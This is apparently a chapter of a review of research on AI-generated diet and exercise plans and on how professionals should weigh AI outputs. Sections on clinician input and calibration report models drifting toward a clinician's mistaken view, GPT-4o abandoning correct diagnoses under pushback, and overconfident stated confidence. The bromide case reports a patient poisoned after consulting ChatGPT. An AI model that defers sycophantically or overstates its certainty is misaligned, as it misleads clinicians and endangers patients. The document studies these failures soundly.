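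Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Exercise Prescriptions for At-Risk Populations*, asked Google's Gemini 2.5 to write exercise plans for three fictional clients: a man of 55 with type 2 diabetes and obesity, a woman of 70 with knee osteoarthritis and a previous fall, and a man of 60 recovering from colon cancer surgery. They wrote three versions of the request for each client. The first gave basic information, the second added exercise guidelines and contraindications, and the most detailed required a template with set fields for safety and personalisation. They ran each request five times, producing 45 plans, and three experts rated every plan on ten criteria.

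With the minimal request, plans averaged 3.00 out of 5 for how well they reflected the client's particular conditions, the lowest score of the ten criteria. Adding the guidelines raised this to 3.42, but adding the template as well lowered it to 3.29. The safety score rose from 3.69 to 4.07 with the guidelines and fell back to 3.69 with the template. The guidelines seem to have helped, but adding the template to them did not.

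The researchers did not test these differences statistically, and with three raters the pattern could be due to chance. They also suggest that the guideline version may have scored better because its plans matched the experts' criteria more closely, rather than because the model's judgement improved.

A model can also set a sensible exercise intensity for someone taking medication. Perrero, Gardalini and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of AI-generated exercise prescriptions for diverse cardiac conditions in rehabilitation*, had DeepSeek-V3 write a programme for an imaginary 65-year-old man with an irregular heartbeat who took a beta-blocker. It set the intensity by how hard the exercise should feel, at 11 to 13 on the Borg scale, which runs from 6 to 20. This avoids the 220-minus-age formula, which doesn't account for a beta-blocker's effect on heart rate. But the prompt had named the Borg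 scale, and a trainer who doesn't know to ask for it may get a heart-rate zone instead.

### Guidelines that conflict

Entering every fact can also make the task harder, because clinical guidelines mostly deal with one disease at a time and the client has two. Whole grains and legumes suit his diabetes, but they contain phosphorus and potassium, which his kidney disease may require him to limit, so someone has to decide which advice should take priority. Ponzo and colleagues, cited by Göz and colleagues, tested ten chatbots on one complicated patient in 2024, and three recommended both more protein and less.

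Göz and colleagues ran a much larger test, using 76 synthetic cases based on six conditions: type 2 diabetes, chronic kidney disease, high blood pressure, obesity, gout and coeliac disease. The patient had one condition in 24 cases, two in 40 and three in 12. In the two-condition cases, the dietary guidelines for the conditions conflicted in 32 and agreed in 8. In October 2026, nine models answered every case once in Turkish and once in English, giving 1,368 answers. Each answer had to set daily targets, lay out a day's meals and explain the precautions. The researchers told the models to consider all diagnoses, drugs and test results together, but did not name any guideline.

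Each case had its own checklist, based on published guidelines and on rules a dietitian had reviewed. Most of the 816 items were things an answer must contain, such as a protein range. Others were things it must avoid, such as bread in a coeliac diet, and 60 covered how it should settle a conflict. Safety items and central targets counted double. A panel of three or four other language models graded the answers, and none graded answers from its own developer's models.

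The judges also listed any recommendation that could harm the particular patient. Some were clinical hazards, such as unsuitable foods or drug interactions, and others were energy or protein targets outside the proper range. The last column of the table covers only the clinical hazards. Each cell gives the English result first, then the Turkish.

| Model | Checklist covered | Conflicts fully resolved | Answers with a clinical hazard |
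| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 90% / 92% | 89% / 86% | 0.0% / 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91% / 90% | 80% / 83% | 1.3% / 2.6% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 87% / 87% | 75% / 66% | 2.6% / 3.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 86% / 86% | 64% / 73% | 14.5% / 19.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 85% / 85% | 64% / 57% | 11.8% / 22.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81% / 83% | 67% / 64% | 11.8% / 13.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50% / 44% | 5% / 0% | 30.3% / 52.6% |
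| Cosmos-8B | 39% / 26% | 0% / 0% | 59.2% / 72.4% |
| Trendyol-LLM-7B | 27% / 26% | 0% / 0% | 60.5% / 65.8% |

Every model did worse on conflicts, where it had to decide what to do when two pieces of good advice clashed, than on the checklist as a whole. Part of that gap exists because the conflict column gives no credit for a half-right answer. But even with half marks allowed, conflict items averaged 0.59 out of 1 across all models, compared with 0.65 for including required content and 0.94 for leaving out forbidden advice.

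The number of diagnoses made little difference to average coverage in English, which was 71% for patients with one condition and 72% for patients with three. A dietitian therefore shouldn't assume that a draft is sound just because the patient has few diagnoses.

Turkish answers covered 2 percentage points less of the checklist on average, mainly in the conflict cases and in open-weight models. Cosmos-8B and Trendyol-LLM-7B, two models adapted specifically to Turkish, came last and also scored lowest on whether the food and portions suited Turkey. So a clinic shouldn't pick a model merely because it is local.

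A majority of judges flagged 27.8% of English answers and 36.4% of Turkish ones for a hazard or a bad target. The weakest models gave many of the flagged answers, and the rate for the GPT and Claude models was only 5 to 8%. Among the six strongest models, 97 of the 135 flagged answers concerned kidney disease, although it appeared in only 24 of the 76 cases. The strongest models therefore went wrong most often on cases like that of the trainer's client.

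These results describe models that received a complete and tidy case. Real records have gaps and contradictions, and the trainer's first request contained only three facts. The 89% success rate at resolving conflicts does not apply when a chatbot lacks the information that would reveal a conflict. The cases also had flaws. In 11 of the 24 kidney cases, the patient's creatinine, the blood result laboratories use to calculate eGFR, implied an eGFR more than 10 points away from the stated one. However, the researchers ran models with adjustable reasoning at a low setting, so the scores may understate what those models can do.

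Another weakness is that AI judges may share blind spots with the models they grade. As a check, the dietitian rated 24 answers without seeing the judges' verdicts and agreed with the panel on 271 of 300 checklist items. This is good evidence that the judges applied the checklist properly, but weaker evidence that the checklist was right, because the same dietitian had approved its rules. The safety flags are even less reliable, since the judges were unanimous about whether an answer deserved one in only 45% of cases. The panel did flag all eight answers that the dietitian considered dangerous, but that is a small sample.

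Göz and colleagues conclude that none of the nine models is suitable for unsupervised use, and they recommend that reviewers check conflicts and kidney-related targets first. Their conclusion is consistent with the Turkish Dietetic Association's view of AI output as a draft.

### Wrong numbers

In one of their worked cases, the draft handled the hard question of protein correctly but got energy intake wrong. The patient is a 46-year-old woman who weighs 91.5 kg and has obesity and an eGFR of 35. GPT-6 Luna put her protein at about 50 g a day, within the correct range of 37 to 53 g, and warned against high-protein diets. But it set her energy intake at about 1,500 kcal, below the 1,668 to 1,868 kcal the researchers had calculated. Two of the three judges flagged this as a safety problem. A hurried reviewer who saw that the protein was right might well have missed the energy figure.

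Göz and colleagues accept that other energy targets could be correct where guidelines leave room for judgement. But several studies have found that chatbot diets provide too little energy. The earlier work Göz and colleagues cite includes plans that contained roughly 10 to 25% less energy than the user had asked for.

*Artificial intelligence diet plans underestimate nutrient intake compared to dietitians in adolescents* (Bilen, Kalkan and Yılmaz Önal, 2026) found an even larger gap in plans for teenagers. The study asked free versions of five chatbots for three-day diets for four imaginary 15-year-olds, two boys and two girls, who were overweight or obese. On average, the chatbots' plans contained 695 kcal a day less than a dietitian's plan for the same teenager, with about 115 g less carbohydrate and 20 g less protein. Fat supplied 41.5 to 44.5% of the energy in the chatbots' plans (the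 recommended range is 25 to 35%), and carbohydrate supplied 32.4 to 36.3% (the recommended range is 45 to 65%).

The dietitian's plans are an imperfect standard for comparison. One dietitian wrote a single day's menu for each teenager, and fat supplied 36 to 37% of the energy in those menus, also above the recommended range. A bigger problem is that the researchers' sample request was for a weight-loss plan, while the dietitian did not cut energy at all for the two teenagers who were overweight but not obese. Some of the 695 kcal may therefore come from chatbots doing what the user asked. That is arguably still a failure, since a dietitian would first consider whether a growing 15-year-old should be losing weight.

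AI diet plans don't always contain too much fat. In *An Analysis of the Nutritional Value of Diets* (Dobrowolski, 2026), diets from ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot averaged 22 to 28% of energy from fat and 54 to 59% from carbohydrate. So a dietitian can't rely on a rule of thumb such as "chatbots give too much fat" to correct drafts, and has to work out the totals for each one.

### A plan nobody revises

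Suppose the client gets a plan that is correct at the time and does well on it. After five months he weighs 72 kg, his eGFR has fallen to 28, and his doctor has changed the dose of his beta-blocker. At 0.8 g/kg, his protein limit drops only slightly, from 64 g to about 58 g, but the fall in kidney function could change much more of his diet, including how much potassium he can safely eat.

Models can vary a diet by stage if someone tells them the stage. *Guideline Compliance of Artificial Intelligence–Generated Diet Plans After Bariatric Surgery* examines 360 diets that ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and Grok-3 wrote for 40 simulated patients, covering days 5, 16 and 35 after weight-loss surgery. The diets differed by model and by day. ChatGPT's had the highest share of protein on day 5, with a median of 34% of energy, while Grok's had the highest on days 16 and 35, at 38% and 40%. The researchers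 fixed the days in advance, but in practice the client or the professional has to notice that circumstances have changed and ask for a new plan.

Exercise programmes often schedule changes in advance. The DeepSeek programme that Perrero and colleagues obtained for a man two weeks after a heart attack started with 10 to 15 minutes of exercise and rose to 20 to 30. That increase is sensible if he recovers on schedule. But the model had only a fixed description of him, with no information about his symptoms or his response to training, so it could not delay the increase if he became breathless in the second week.

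Little research follows people on AI diet and exercise plans for long. Liu, Huang and Shen (2026), in *Is generative artificial intelligence catalyzing a paradigmatic transformation in sport science?*, reviewed 64 studies and found that most evaluated or explored the technology. There were few rigorous trials, and the interventions were short.

### Experts disagree about what a good plan is

Most of these findings rest on expert ratings, and experts can differ widely. Choi and colleagues measured agreement between raters with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), where 1 means perfect agreement and a value near 0 means agreement no better than chance. For the overall scores of their 45 plans, the ICC was 0.139 (95% confidence interval −0.350 to 0.482) for the average of three experts' scores, which works out at about 0.05 for a single expert's score.

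The three experts gave the five knee osteoarthritis plans from the template request average scores of 4.20, 2.96 and 4.12. The researchers attribute the low ICC to the second expert, who they say consistently gave lower scores. But the same expert gave the template plans for the man with diabetes 4.34, above the other two experts' 3.78 and 3.62. The experts' written comments offer a better explanation, which is that some cared most about strict adherence to contraindications, while others gave more weight to practicality and to making the exercise progressively harder.

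Agreement on whether a plan followed the guidelines was below zero (−0.358), which is surprising because those guidelines are published. Agreement was highest on clarity (0.384).

Each expert's scores were consistent across the ten criteria, with a Cronbach's alpha (a measure of this consistency) above 0.92 for all three. Choi and colleagues take this as a sign that each expert applied a steady personal standard. It could also mean that an expert who liked a plan gave it high marks for everything. The ICC could also be low because the 45 plans were nearly equal in quality, so that small differences in the experts' tastes outweighed the real differences between plans.

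One expert's approval is therefore weak evidence that another would approve. Some of this disagreement is legitimate, since two good trainers may differ over how fast a man of 58 should add weight to the bar, but they should agree on whether the plan needs to account for his kidney disease. Ratings that mix the two kinds of question are hard to interpret.

This affects how much weight to give the DeepSeek simulation, which had the best safety scores of any study here. Perrero and colleagues asked DeepSeek for 30-day programmes for five imaginary heart patients, and a cardiologist and a clinical exercise physiologist rated them. Out of 5, the programmes averaged 5.0 for safety (4.8 to 5.0 across patients), 4.5 for adherence to guidelines and 4.3 for clinical plausibility. The reviewers found no clearly unsafe recommendation, but considered the programmes templates that a clinician would still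 have to adapt.

These results call for caution because the request told the model to "Prioritize safety above all else" and listed the components of a good programme. Two raters scored the output, and no clinician wrote a programme for comparison. The scores are also puzzling, because two ratings in whole points can only average to a whole or half point, yet the article reports figures such as 4.3 and 4.8.

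A safe exercise plan may also do too little. *Artificial intelligence applications in exercise and physical activity for public health* (Parlakyıldız and Koçak, 2026) summarises a study by Dergaa and colleagues in which GPT-4 wrote programmes for five imaginary people. The programmes tended to put safety ahead of training effect and were not precisely tailored to each person's health conditions and goals. A client who trains too lightly for a year may have no injury to report but still not gain the strength he wanted.

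### The bromide case

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who changed his diet without professional guidance. He was worried about the harms of table salt (sodium chloride). He asked ChatGPT how to remove chloride from his diet, then spent three months replacing it with sodium bromide, a former sedative, according to BOOM's *Study Links ChatGPT Diet Advice To Rare Case Of Bromide Toxicity*. He had bought the sodium bromide online, and he went to an emergency department with paranoia and hallucinations, according to Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'*. He was diagnosed with bromism, which is poisoning from long exposure to bromide.

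The physicians could not verify the exchange, so nobody knows exactly what ChatGPT told the man. It may have recommended bromide as food, or named it as a substitute for some other purpose, such as cleaning. One case doesn't show how often such things happen, but it does show how far a person can follow a bad idea when nobody else examines it. A dietitian who heard the plan would have asked why he wanted to avoid chloride, and would probably have stopped him when he mentioned bromide.

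The hospital also did not know at first that the man had been consuming bromide. El.kz's *Case of bromism influenced by use of AI* (2025), which quotes the medical report, says he arrived saying that his neighbour was poisoning him and initially reported taking no medicines or supplements. His chloride reading was 126 mmol/L, well above the normal maximum of 108, even though he had been avoiding chloride. Bromide can register as chloride in a blood test, so the reading was misleading until the hospital knew what he had been eating.

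OpenAI answered Live Science's questions by pointing to its terms, which tell users not to rely on its output as "a sole source". A man who has already decided to cut chloride from his diet is unlikely to look them up. The terms for ChatGPT for Healthcare ask clinicians to use independent judgement and not to rely "primarily or solely" on the output, according to Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma*.

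### Where current models do well

The best models now handle simple cases well. Göz and colleagues report that, in Turkish, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 covered about nine-tenths of the checklist for patients with one condition, and the judges flagged none of the models' 48 answers. They add that 48 unflagged answers do not establish safety. Still, when a patient has one well-documented disease, a dietitian can reasonably start from either model's draft.

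Chatbots also do well on general questions. In *Evaluation of AI-generated versus registered dietitian-authored nutrition responses*, Ayres, Nadery and Henfridsson took 100 questions that dietitians had answered on public websites and put them to ChatGPT-4o in September 2024. Practising dietitians, who did not know the source of the answers, rated ChatGPT's at 4.48 out of 5 for quality and the original answers at 2.56. They rated 96% of ChatGPT's answers at or above the "good" mark for quality, compared with 3% of the originals. ChatGPT also scored higher for empathy, at 4.62 against 3.21.

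Four dietitians rated one set and a different four rated the other, so stricter raters could explain part of the wide gap, but probably not all of it. The human answers also came from websites, where dietitians may write briefly for general readers, and they were easier to read than ChatGPT's. The result suggests that ChatGPT explains nutrition well, but it does not show that ChatGPT could treat the trainer's client.

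AI exercise programmes have similar strengths and faults. Liu and colleagues found that models generally produced well-structured programmes that followed guidelines, especially when the request was detailed, and that some programmes were hard to tell from a human coach's. But the models repeatedly made mistakes in health screening, in setting moderate to high intensities, and in distinguishing training for muscle size from training for strength. Trainers often had to revise the programmes by hand.

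Only two of the 64 studies in that review were randomised trials. In one, overweight young adults followed a ChatGPT-4 programme for eight weeks, and their body mass index and muscular endurance improved, although the trial had a moderate risk of bias. In a weaker, non-randomised comparison, programmes from human coaches improved sport-specific endurance and explosive power more than AI programmes did. Liu and colleagues point out that nobody has yet shown that plans rated more highly by experts give clients better results.

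## How to weigh an AI output against other evidence

A professional who knows how AI drafts tend to fail must still decide how much a particular output should change her view of a client. The usual advice is to treat it as one input among many. In practice, she forms a rough view from the other evidence, considers how much the output should shift it, and looks for facts that would settle any disagreement. The inputs don't all deserve equal weight. A well-tested risk score can deserve more than a hurried physical examination, and a chatbot's guess can deserve almost none.

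*Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, an interview study of trainee family doctors in Germany, describes trainees who first list possible diagnoses themselves and then use a language model to find any they missed. One said, "I let myself be inspired, but I don't let myself be persuaded." Refusing to be persuaded is sensible when the suggestions are open-ended, but it goes too far as a general rule, because good evidence should sometimes change a professional's mind.

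### What the other inputs add

| Input | What it can add to an AI output | Example from the trainer's client |
| --- | --- | --- |
| History | Facts that nobody entered | Kidney disease, diabetes and two drugs |
| Examination | The client's condition today | Swollen ankles, or breathlessness at an easy pace |
| Measurements | Current values and their trend | An eGFR that has fallen from 38 to 28 |
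| Guidelines | A recommendation with a source that anyone can check | The protein limit of 0.8 g/kg |
| The client's aims | Which trade-offs he will accept | He may prefer slower fat loss to giving up family meals |
| Colleagues | Experience of similar clients, and questions nobody has asked | A kidney dietitian who asks about his potassium |

A language model usually works from the case as somebody described it, while a professional can go back and ask the client for more information. *Artificial intelligence in clinical decision-making*, which compared ChatGPT 5.0 and Gemini 3.0 on ear problems, notes that such models tend to rely on the details provided without requesting more.

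Clinicians often compare AI to a colleague who gives a second opinion, but they disagree about how expert it is. In *Exploring the Views of Dermatologists, General Practitioners, and Melanographers*, an interview study on melanoma detection, some participants regarded the software as a highly experienced adviser and others as a less expert one. How much to trust a second opinion depends on how often it is right, which is known for some tools.

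### Bayes' rule

Suppose a tool screens people for undiagnosed kidney disease. It flags 90% of people who have the disease (its sensitivity) and leaves 90% of healthy people unflagged (its specificity). Many people would guess that someone it flags has a 90% chance of having the disease.

If an AI tool flags 90% of people who have a disease and 10% of people who don't, the share of its flags that are right depends on how common the disease is. In a gym where 2% of members have it, the tool flags 18 of the 20 ill members in every 1,000 and 98 of the 980 healthy ones, so only 18 of its 116 flags, or 15.5%, are right. In a diabetes clinic where 20% of patients have the disease, it flags 180 of the 200 ill patients in every 1,000 and 80 of the 800 healthy ones, so 69% of its flags are right.

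Bayes' rule gives the same results with less counting if one works in odds, which are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false:

odds after the output = odds before the output × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio measures how much more often the output appears when the condition is present than when it is absent. For a flag, it equals sensitivity divided by (1 − specificity), which here is 0.9 / 0.1 = 9. The flag therefore multiplies the gym member's odds from 2:98 to 18:98 (15.5%) and the clinic patient's from 20:80 to 180:80 (69%), the same probabilities as before.

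The absence of a flag has a likelihood ratio too, 0.1 / 0.9, or one ninth. It lowers the gym member's chance of disease from 2% to 0.2%, and the clinic patient's from 20% to 2.7%. That is reassuring for the gym member, but a physician might still test the clinic patient.

Although 84.5% of this tool's flags are wrong, a flag raises the probability that a member has kidney disease nearly eightfold. A blood test is cheap, so the flag is a good reason to order one, but it is not enough reason to tell the member he has the disease.

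The starting figure should come from people similar to the client, so for a gym member with diabetes, the rate among the clinic's patients may be the better choice. A rough figure is often enough. If the trainer isn't sure whether the chance before the flag was 1% or 5%, the chance after it lies between 8% and 32%, and he should suggest a blood test either way.

### The same tool in a different population

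The example used the same sensitivity and specificity for the gym and the clinic. In practice, they often differ between settings, because the severity of the disease varies among those who have it, as do the other conditions of those who don't.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested a model that hundreds of US hospitals use. The model, sold by the health record software supplier Epic, scores each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from 0 to 100. The researchers followed its second version through 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. For each health system, they found the cutoff score that would catch 60% of sepsis cases, then counted the false alarms. The likelihood ratios below follow from their published figures.

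| Health system | Visits with sepsis | Score that catches 60% | Specificity | Likelihood ratio of a flag | Flagged visits with sepsis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 14 | 83% | 3.5 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 29 | 88% | 5 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 37 | 94% | 10 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 35 | 96% | 15 | 20% |

At these thresholds, a score of 30 would flag a patient in Michigan or Oregon but not at Emory or MetroHealth. As evidence of sepsis, a flag at MetroHealth is about four times as strong as one in Michigan. Flags in Oregon are weaker evidence than flags at MetroHealth, but they are right more often because sepsis is more common among Oregon's patients. These differences remained even though all four systems had tuned the model on their own past patients.

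Wong and colleagues suggest that the model is better at detecting infections that began before the patient arrived than those that began in hospital. The Michigan and Oregon sites were specialist centres with more complicated patients. In Michigan, 30% of sepsis cases arose in the first hour, before a blood count was available and the model could give a reliable score. The study excluded these cases, so the 60% sensitivity overstates the share of all sepsis cases the model would catch.

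The last column counts an alert as correct if the patient developed sepsis at any later point in the visit. If an alert counts only when sepsis develops within 12 hours, staff would need to evaluate 21 to 35 alerts to find one case.

Epic reported an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86 for this version, fairly close to the range of 0.82 to 0.92 across the four systems. (The AUROC is the chance that a model scores a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.) The first version did much worse in outside tests, where its AUROC ranged from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* found that Epic's prediction tools generally had lower and more variable accuracy in outside studies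 than in the company's own reports. A clinic that buys a malnutrition score should therefore ask how it performed on patients like its own, and test it locally if nobody knows.

### Counting the same evidence twice

A professional can multiply the likelihood ratios of two pieces of evidence only if their errors are independent. Suppose another tool with 90% sensitivity and specificity also flags the gym member. His chance of kidney disease rises from 15.5% to 62% if the two tools make mistakes independently, but stays at 15.5% if the second tool merely reproduces the first one's answers. For most real pairs of tools, the chance falls somewhere between these two figures.

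The risk is greatest when a professional gives a language model her own opinion and then treats its agreement as confirmation. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial with 70 physicians and a customised version of GPT-4. The model was instructed to analyse each case independently before considering the physician's view. In a sample of 58 cases, the model's supposedly independent list of diagnoses contained all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had received them, and 3% when it had not. The researchers ran this comparison only after noticing the pattern in the transcripts, but the gap is very large.

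Newer models also shift toward a clinician's opinion when they are given it. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 configurations of eight models on 61 published hospital cases. The models listed at least three of an expert clinician's diagnoses in 65.8% of runs when given only the case, and in 93.5% when also given the clinician's reasoning. Some of that overlap is legitimate, since the expert's list included the correct diagnosis. But when the reasoning came from a clinician who had missed that diagnosis, the models became less likely to list it, by 5.4 percentage points on average. The drop was 29.8 points for GPT-4o, while Gemini 3 Pro barely changed.

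Lopez and colleagues also argued with the models after they had chosen a diagnosis. GPT-4o switched every time when it was wrong and the clinician argued for the right answer, and 97% of the time when it was right and the clinician argued for a plausible wrong answer. The likelihood ratio of its agreement is therefore about 100/97, or 1.03, which makes its agreement almost no evidence that the clinician is right. GPT-5 with more reasoning switched in 26% and 6% of such cases, respectively, a ratio of about 4. These ratios are rough because the two rates come from different sets of cases, but they suggest that a concession is stronger evidence when it comes from a model that rarely concedes.

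A simple precaution is to give the model all the facts of the case but withhold one's own diagnosis until it has answered. If the professional has already shared her view, saying that she isn't sure of it helps. In the three models that Lopez and colleagues tested this way, such a statement largely restored the accuracy lost when a clinician shared a mistaken view.

Risk scores can also reflect clinicians' own judgments, in ways that are harder to notice. Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, trained models on administrative data from 42.9 million hospital admissions. Using only demographics, admission details and first-day charges, the models predicted deaths in hospital with an AUROC of 0.89, close to published models that used full medical records. Many charges exist because a worried clinician ordered a test or treatment. A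 score based on those charges may rise because she suspected a problem, and she may then treat it as further evidence that she was right. The first Epic sepsis model used antibiotics as a predictor, so starting treatment could affect the score.

A second AI model's agreement is also weaker confirmation than it seems. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the multiple-choice answers of 71 models on one public leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when the models came from different companies.

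The problem affects lawyers too. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, but a majority vote of all 15 scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Weak models may explain part of that shortfall, but a lawyer would still have done better using the best model than following the majority.

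Asking one model the same question repeatedly has similar limits. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed runs in which GPT-4.1 answered each of a set of graduate-level science questions 50 times. In 77% of the results, at least four-fifths of the answers agreed, and 48% of those majority answers were wrong. GPT-4.1 is now old, so current error rates should be lower, but a smaller check on newer Claude models also found confident shared errors.

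Running the same case repeatedly can remove mistakes that a model makes only some of the time. Lopez and colleagues ran each case 20 times and kept only the recommendations that appeared in more than half of the runs. The share of the clinician's potentially fatal suggestions that models repeated fell from 32.1% to 5.3%, while 73.1% of the helpful ones remained. Disagreement between runs is therefore a useful warning, but this method can't catch an error that the model makes every time.

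### Free text and stated confidence

A flag from a tested tool has a likelihood ratio, but a page of advice from a chatbot almost never does. The page may contain 20 claims of varying importance, some only partly right, and an average score on test questions doesn't give the error rate for any one claim.

In the Turkish diet study described earlier, the judges flagged about 15% of the six strongest models' answers as potentially harmful, but roughly a third of their answers for patients with kidney disease. A dietitian who applied the average to the trainer's client would trust the answer far too much. She could correct for this only because the kidney cases were counted separately.

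One possible substitute is to ask the model how confident it is. This helps if the model is well calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) put 2,000 medical multiple-choice questions to six models. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 6 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, and 13 for GPT-4o. Gemini 2.5 ranked second for accuracy but fifth for calibration, because it was overconfident.

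The gap between the models' confidence and their accuracy also varied by subject, from 4 points for skin disease to 14 for social and preventive medicine, where the models were systematically overconfident. A model that is always right but claims only 90% confidence has a 10-point gap, so contrary to what Boie and colleagues say, a gap of that size doesn't imply at least one confidently wrong answer in ten.

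Results for newer models are mixed. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of AI systems that look up answers to questions, found that in the highest confidence band OpenAI's model stated about 98% confidence but was right about 82% of the time. Its stated odds of being right were therefore about 49:1, while its actual odds were less than 5:1. Anthropic's model was close to calibrated when the evidence was easy to find, and mildly overconfident when it was buried in irrelevant material. Across six companies' models, the models stated at least 80% confidence in 72% of their wrong answers, though a provisional rescoring cut this to about half.

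Models can also be underconfident, as Claude Opus 4.6 consistently was in *ConfidenceBench* (2026). Two models in that test were better calibrated than the human tester. But newer models were not always better than older ones, so a professional can't assume that an upgrade has fixed the problem.

An overall figure can also hide a failure on the hardest cases. The model in *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) was right every time in most test conditions, with 75 to 85% confidence. When the case mixed signs of Alzheimer's disease and depression, it was right in only four of nine trials, but its confidence still averaged 73%. Nine trials is a very small sample, but clinicians would most want a second opinion on cases like this.

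A model's stated confidence is better for deciding what to check first than for use in Bayes' rule. Low confidence is a good reason to look harder, but high confidence should not end the review. Stated confidence already reflects some assumption about how common the condition is, so treating it as a likelihood ratio and multiplying it by the clinic's own prevalence would count that information twice.

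### When an output should change the professional's mind

A professional should change her estimate substantially when a tool has a high likelihood ratio in people like her client, uses information she hasn't already counted, and contradicts a view for which she has little evidence. Suppose a physician puts a patient's chance of sepsis at 5% before looking at the data the model uses. A flag with MetroHealth's likelihood ratio of 15 would raise it to 44%, and a flag with Michigan's ratio of 3.5 would raise it to 16%. Either is a reason to re-examine the patient, and at 44% she should no longer regard sepsis as unlikely.

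How sure a clinician needs to be depends on what she will do next. A 15.5% chance of kidney disease justifies a blood test, but even a 69% chance would not justify prescribing a drug with serious side effects if the test could settle the question first.

A dietitian can often directly check the reason given in a free-text output. Suppose the trainer enters his client's full history and the chatbot returns a warning that 128 g of protein is too much for a man with an eGFR of 38. Nobody knows the likelihood ratio of that warning, but a dietitian can look up the guideline in a few minutes. If the guideline supports the warning, she should change the plan, with the guideline as her reason.

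The best reason to disagree with a strong output is a specific fact that the tool lacked. For example, software that estimates kidney function from creatinine can give too low an estimate for a very muscular patient, because muscle produces creatinine. A general feeling that the software is unreliable is a weaker reason. A physician who never changes her estimate when a tool flags a patient is treating the flag's likelihood ratio as 1, and she needs evidence for that as much as she would for a ratio of 15.

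## Why professionals accept wrong AI outputs

A physician who gives an AI sepsis alert the right amount of weight will still act on some false alarms, because no tool is always right. When she follows a false alarm she could have caught, the usual explanation is automation bias. Experiments provide strong evidence that wrong AI advice makes professionals perform worse. Researchers disagree about whether this happens because the advice comes from a machine or because wrong advice misleads people whatever its source.

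### Acting on wrong advice, and missing what the software missed

The dietitian makes an error of commission if she approves 128 g of protein a day for the man with an eGFR of 38 because the draft contains it. She makes an error of omission if no warning appears about the draft's many high-potassium foods and she doesn't consider his ACE inhibitor.

Errors of commission are easier to count because researchers can ask people for an answer, show them the AI's advice, and record how often they replace a correct answer with a wrong one. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier medical studies in which this rate was 6 to 11%, and a meta-analysis in which faulty decision support raised the likelihood of a wrong clinical judgement by 26%.

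Omissions are harder to study because a professional who sees no flag has nothing to accept or reject. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) describes two experiments. In one, physicians became worse at detecting breast cancer on mammograms when they expected AI support. In the other, people's eyes moved less during colonoscopy when software was marking polyps. That saves effort if the software finds everything, but the viewer may not be looking at the part of the screen where it missed something.

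Limited attention is one proposed cause of both errors, since checking takes effort that a busy professional could use elsewhere. Most research links automation bias to multitasking, but Rosbach and colleagues note that it also appears when people have only one task, perhaps because some outputs are hard to verify. For example, the dietitian can accept a week of meals with one click, but adding up the potassium takes much longer. Time pressure, a fluent explanation and the apparent authority of the system could each make her less likely to check.

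### Errors planted in ChatGPT's advice

Physicians trained in AI can still accept its errors. Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training in what language models can do, how to prompt them, and how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations alongside conventional sources, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

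Graders who did not know which group an answer came from scored the physicians' diagnoses, their evidence for and against each one, and their proposed next steps. The group with error-free advice averaged 84.9%, and the group with planted errors averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. If the main score averages all six cases, and the errors lowered scores only in the three cases that contained them, scores in those three dropped by about 28 points.

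The trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?*, lists 50 participants, but the results cover only 44, and dropouts could shift a comparison between groups of 22. The trial also had no untrained group, so it doesn't show that training is useless. The 20 hours of training may have reduced the damage without preventing it. Researchers have since tested nudges that remind physicians of the risk while they work.

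Qazi and colleagues concluded that the errors had induced automation bias. Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied that the result was the ordinary effect of wrong information. If they are right, physicians would have done just as badly after reading the same errors in a textbook or hearing them from a consultant.

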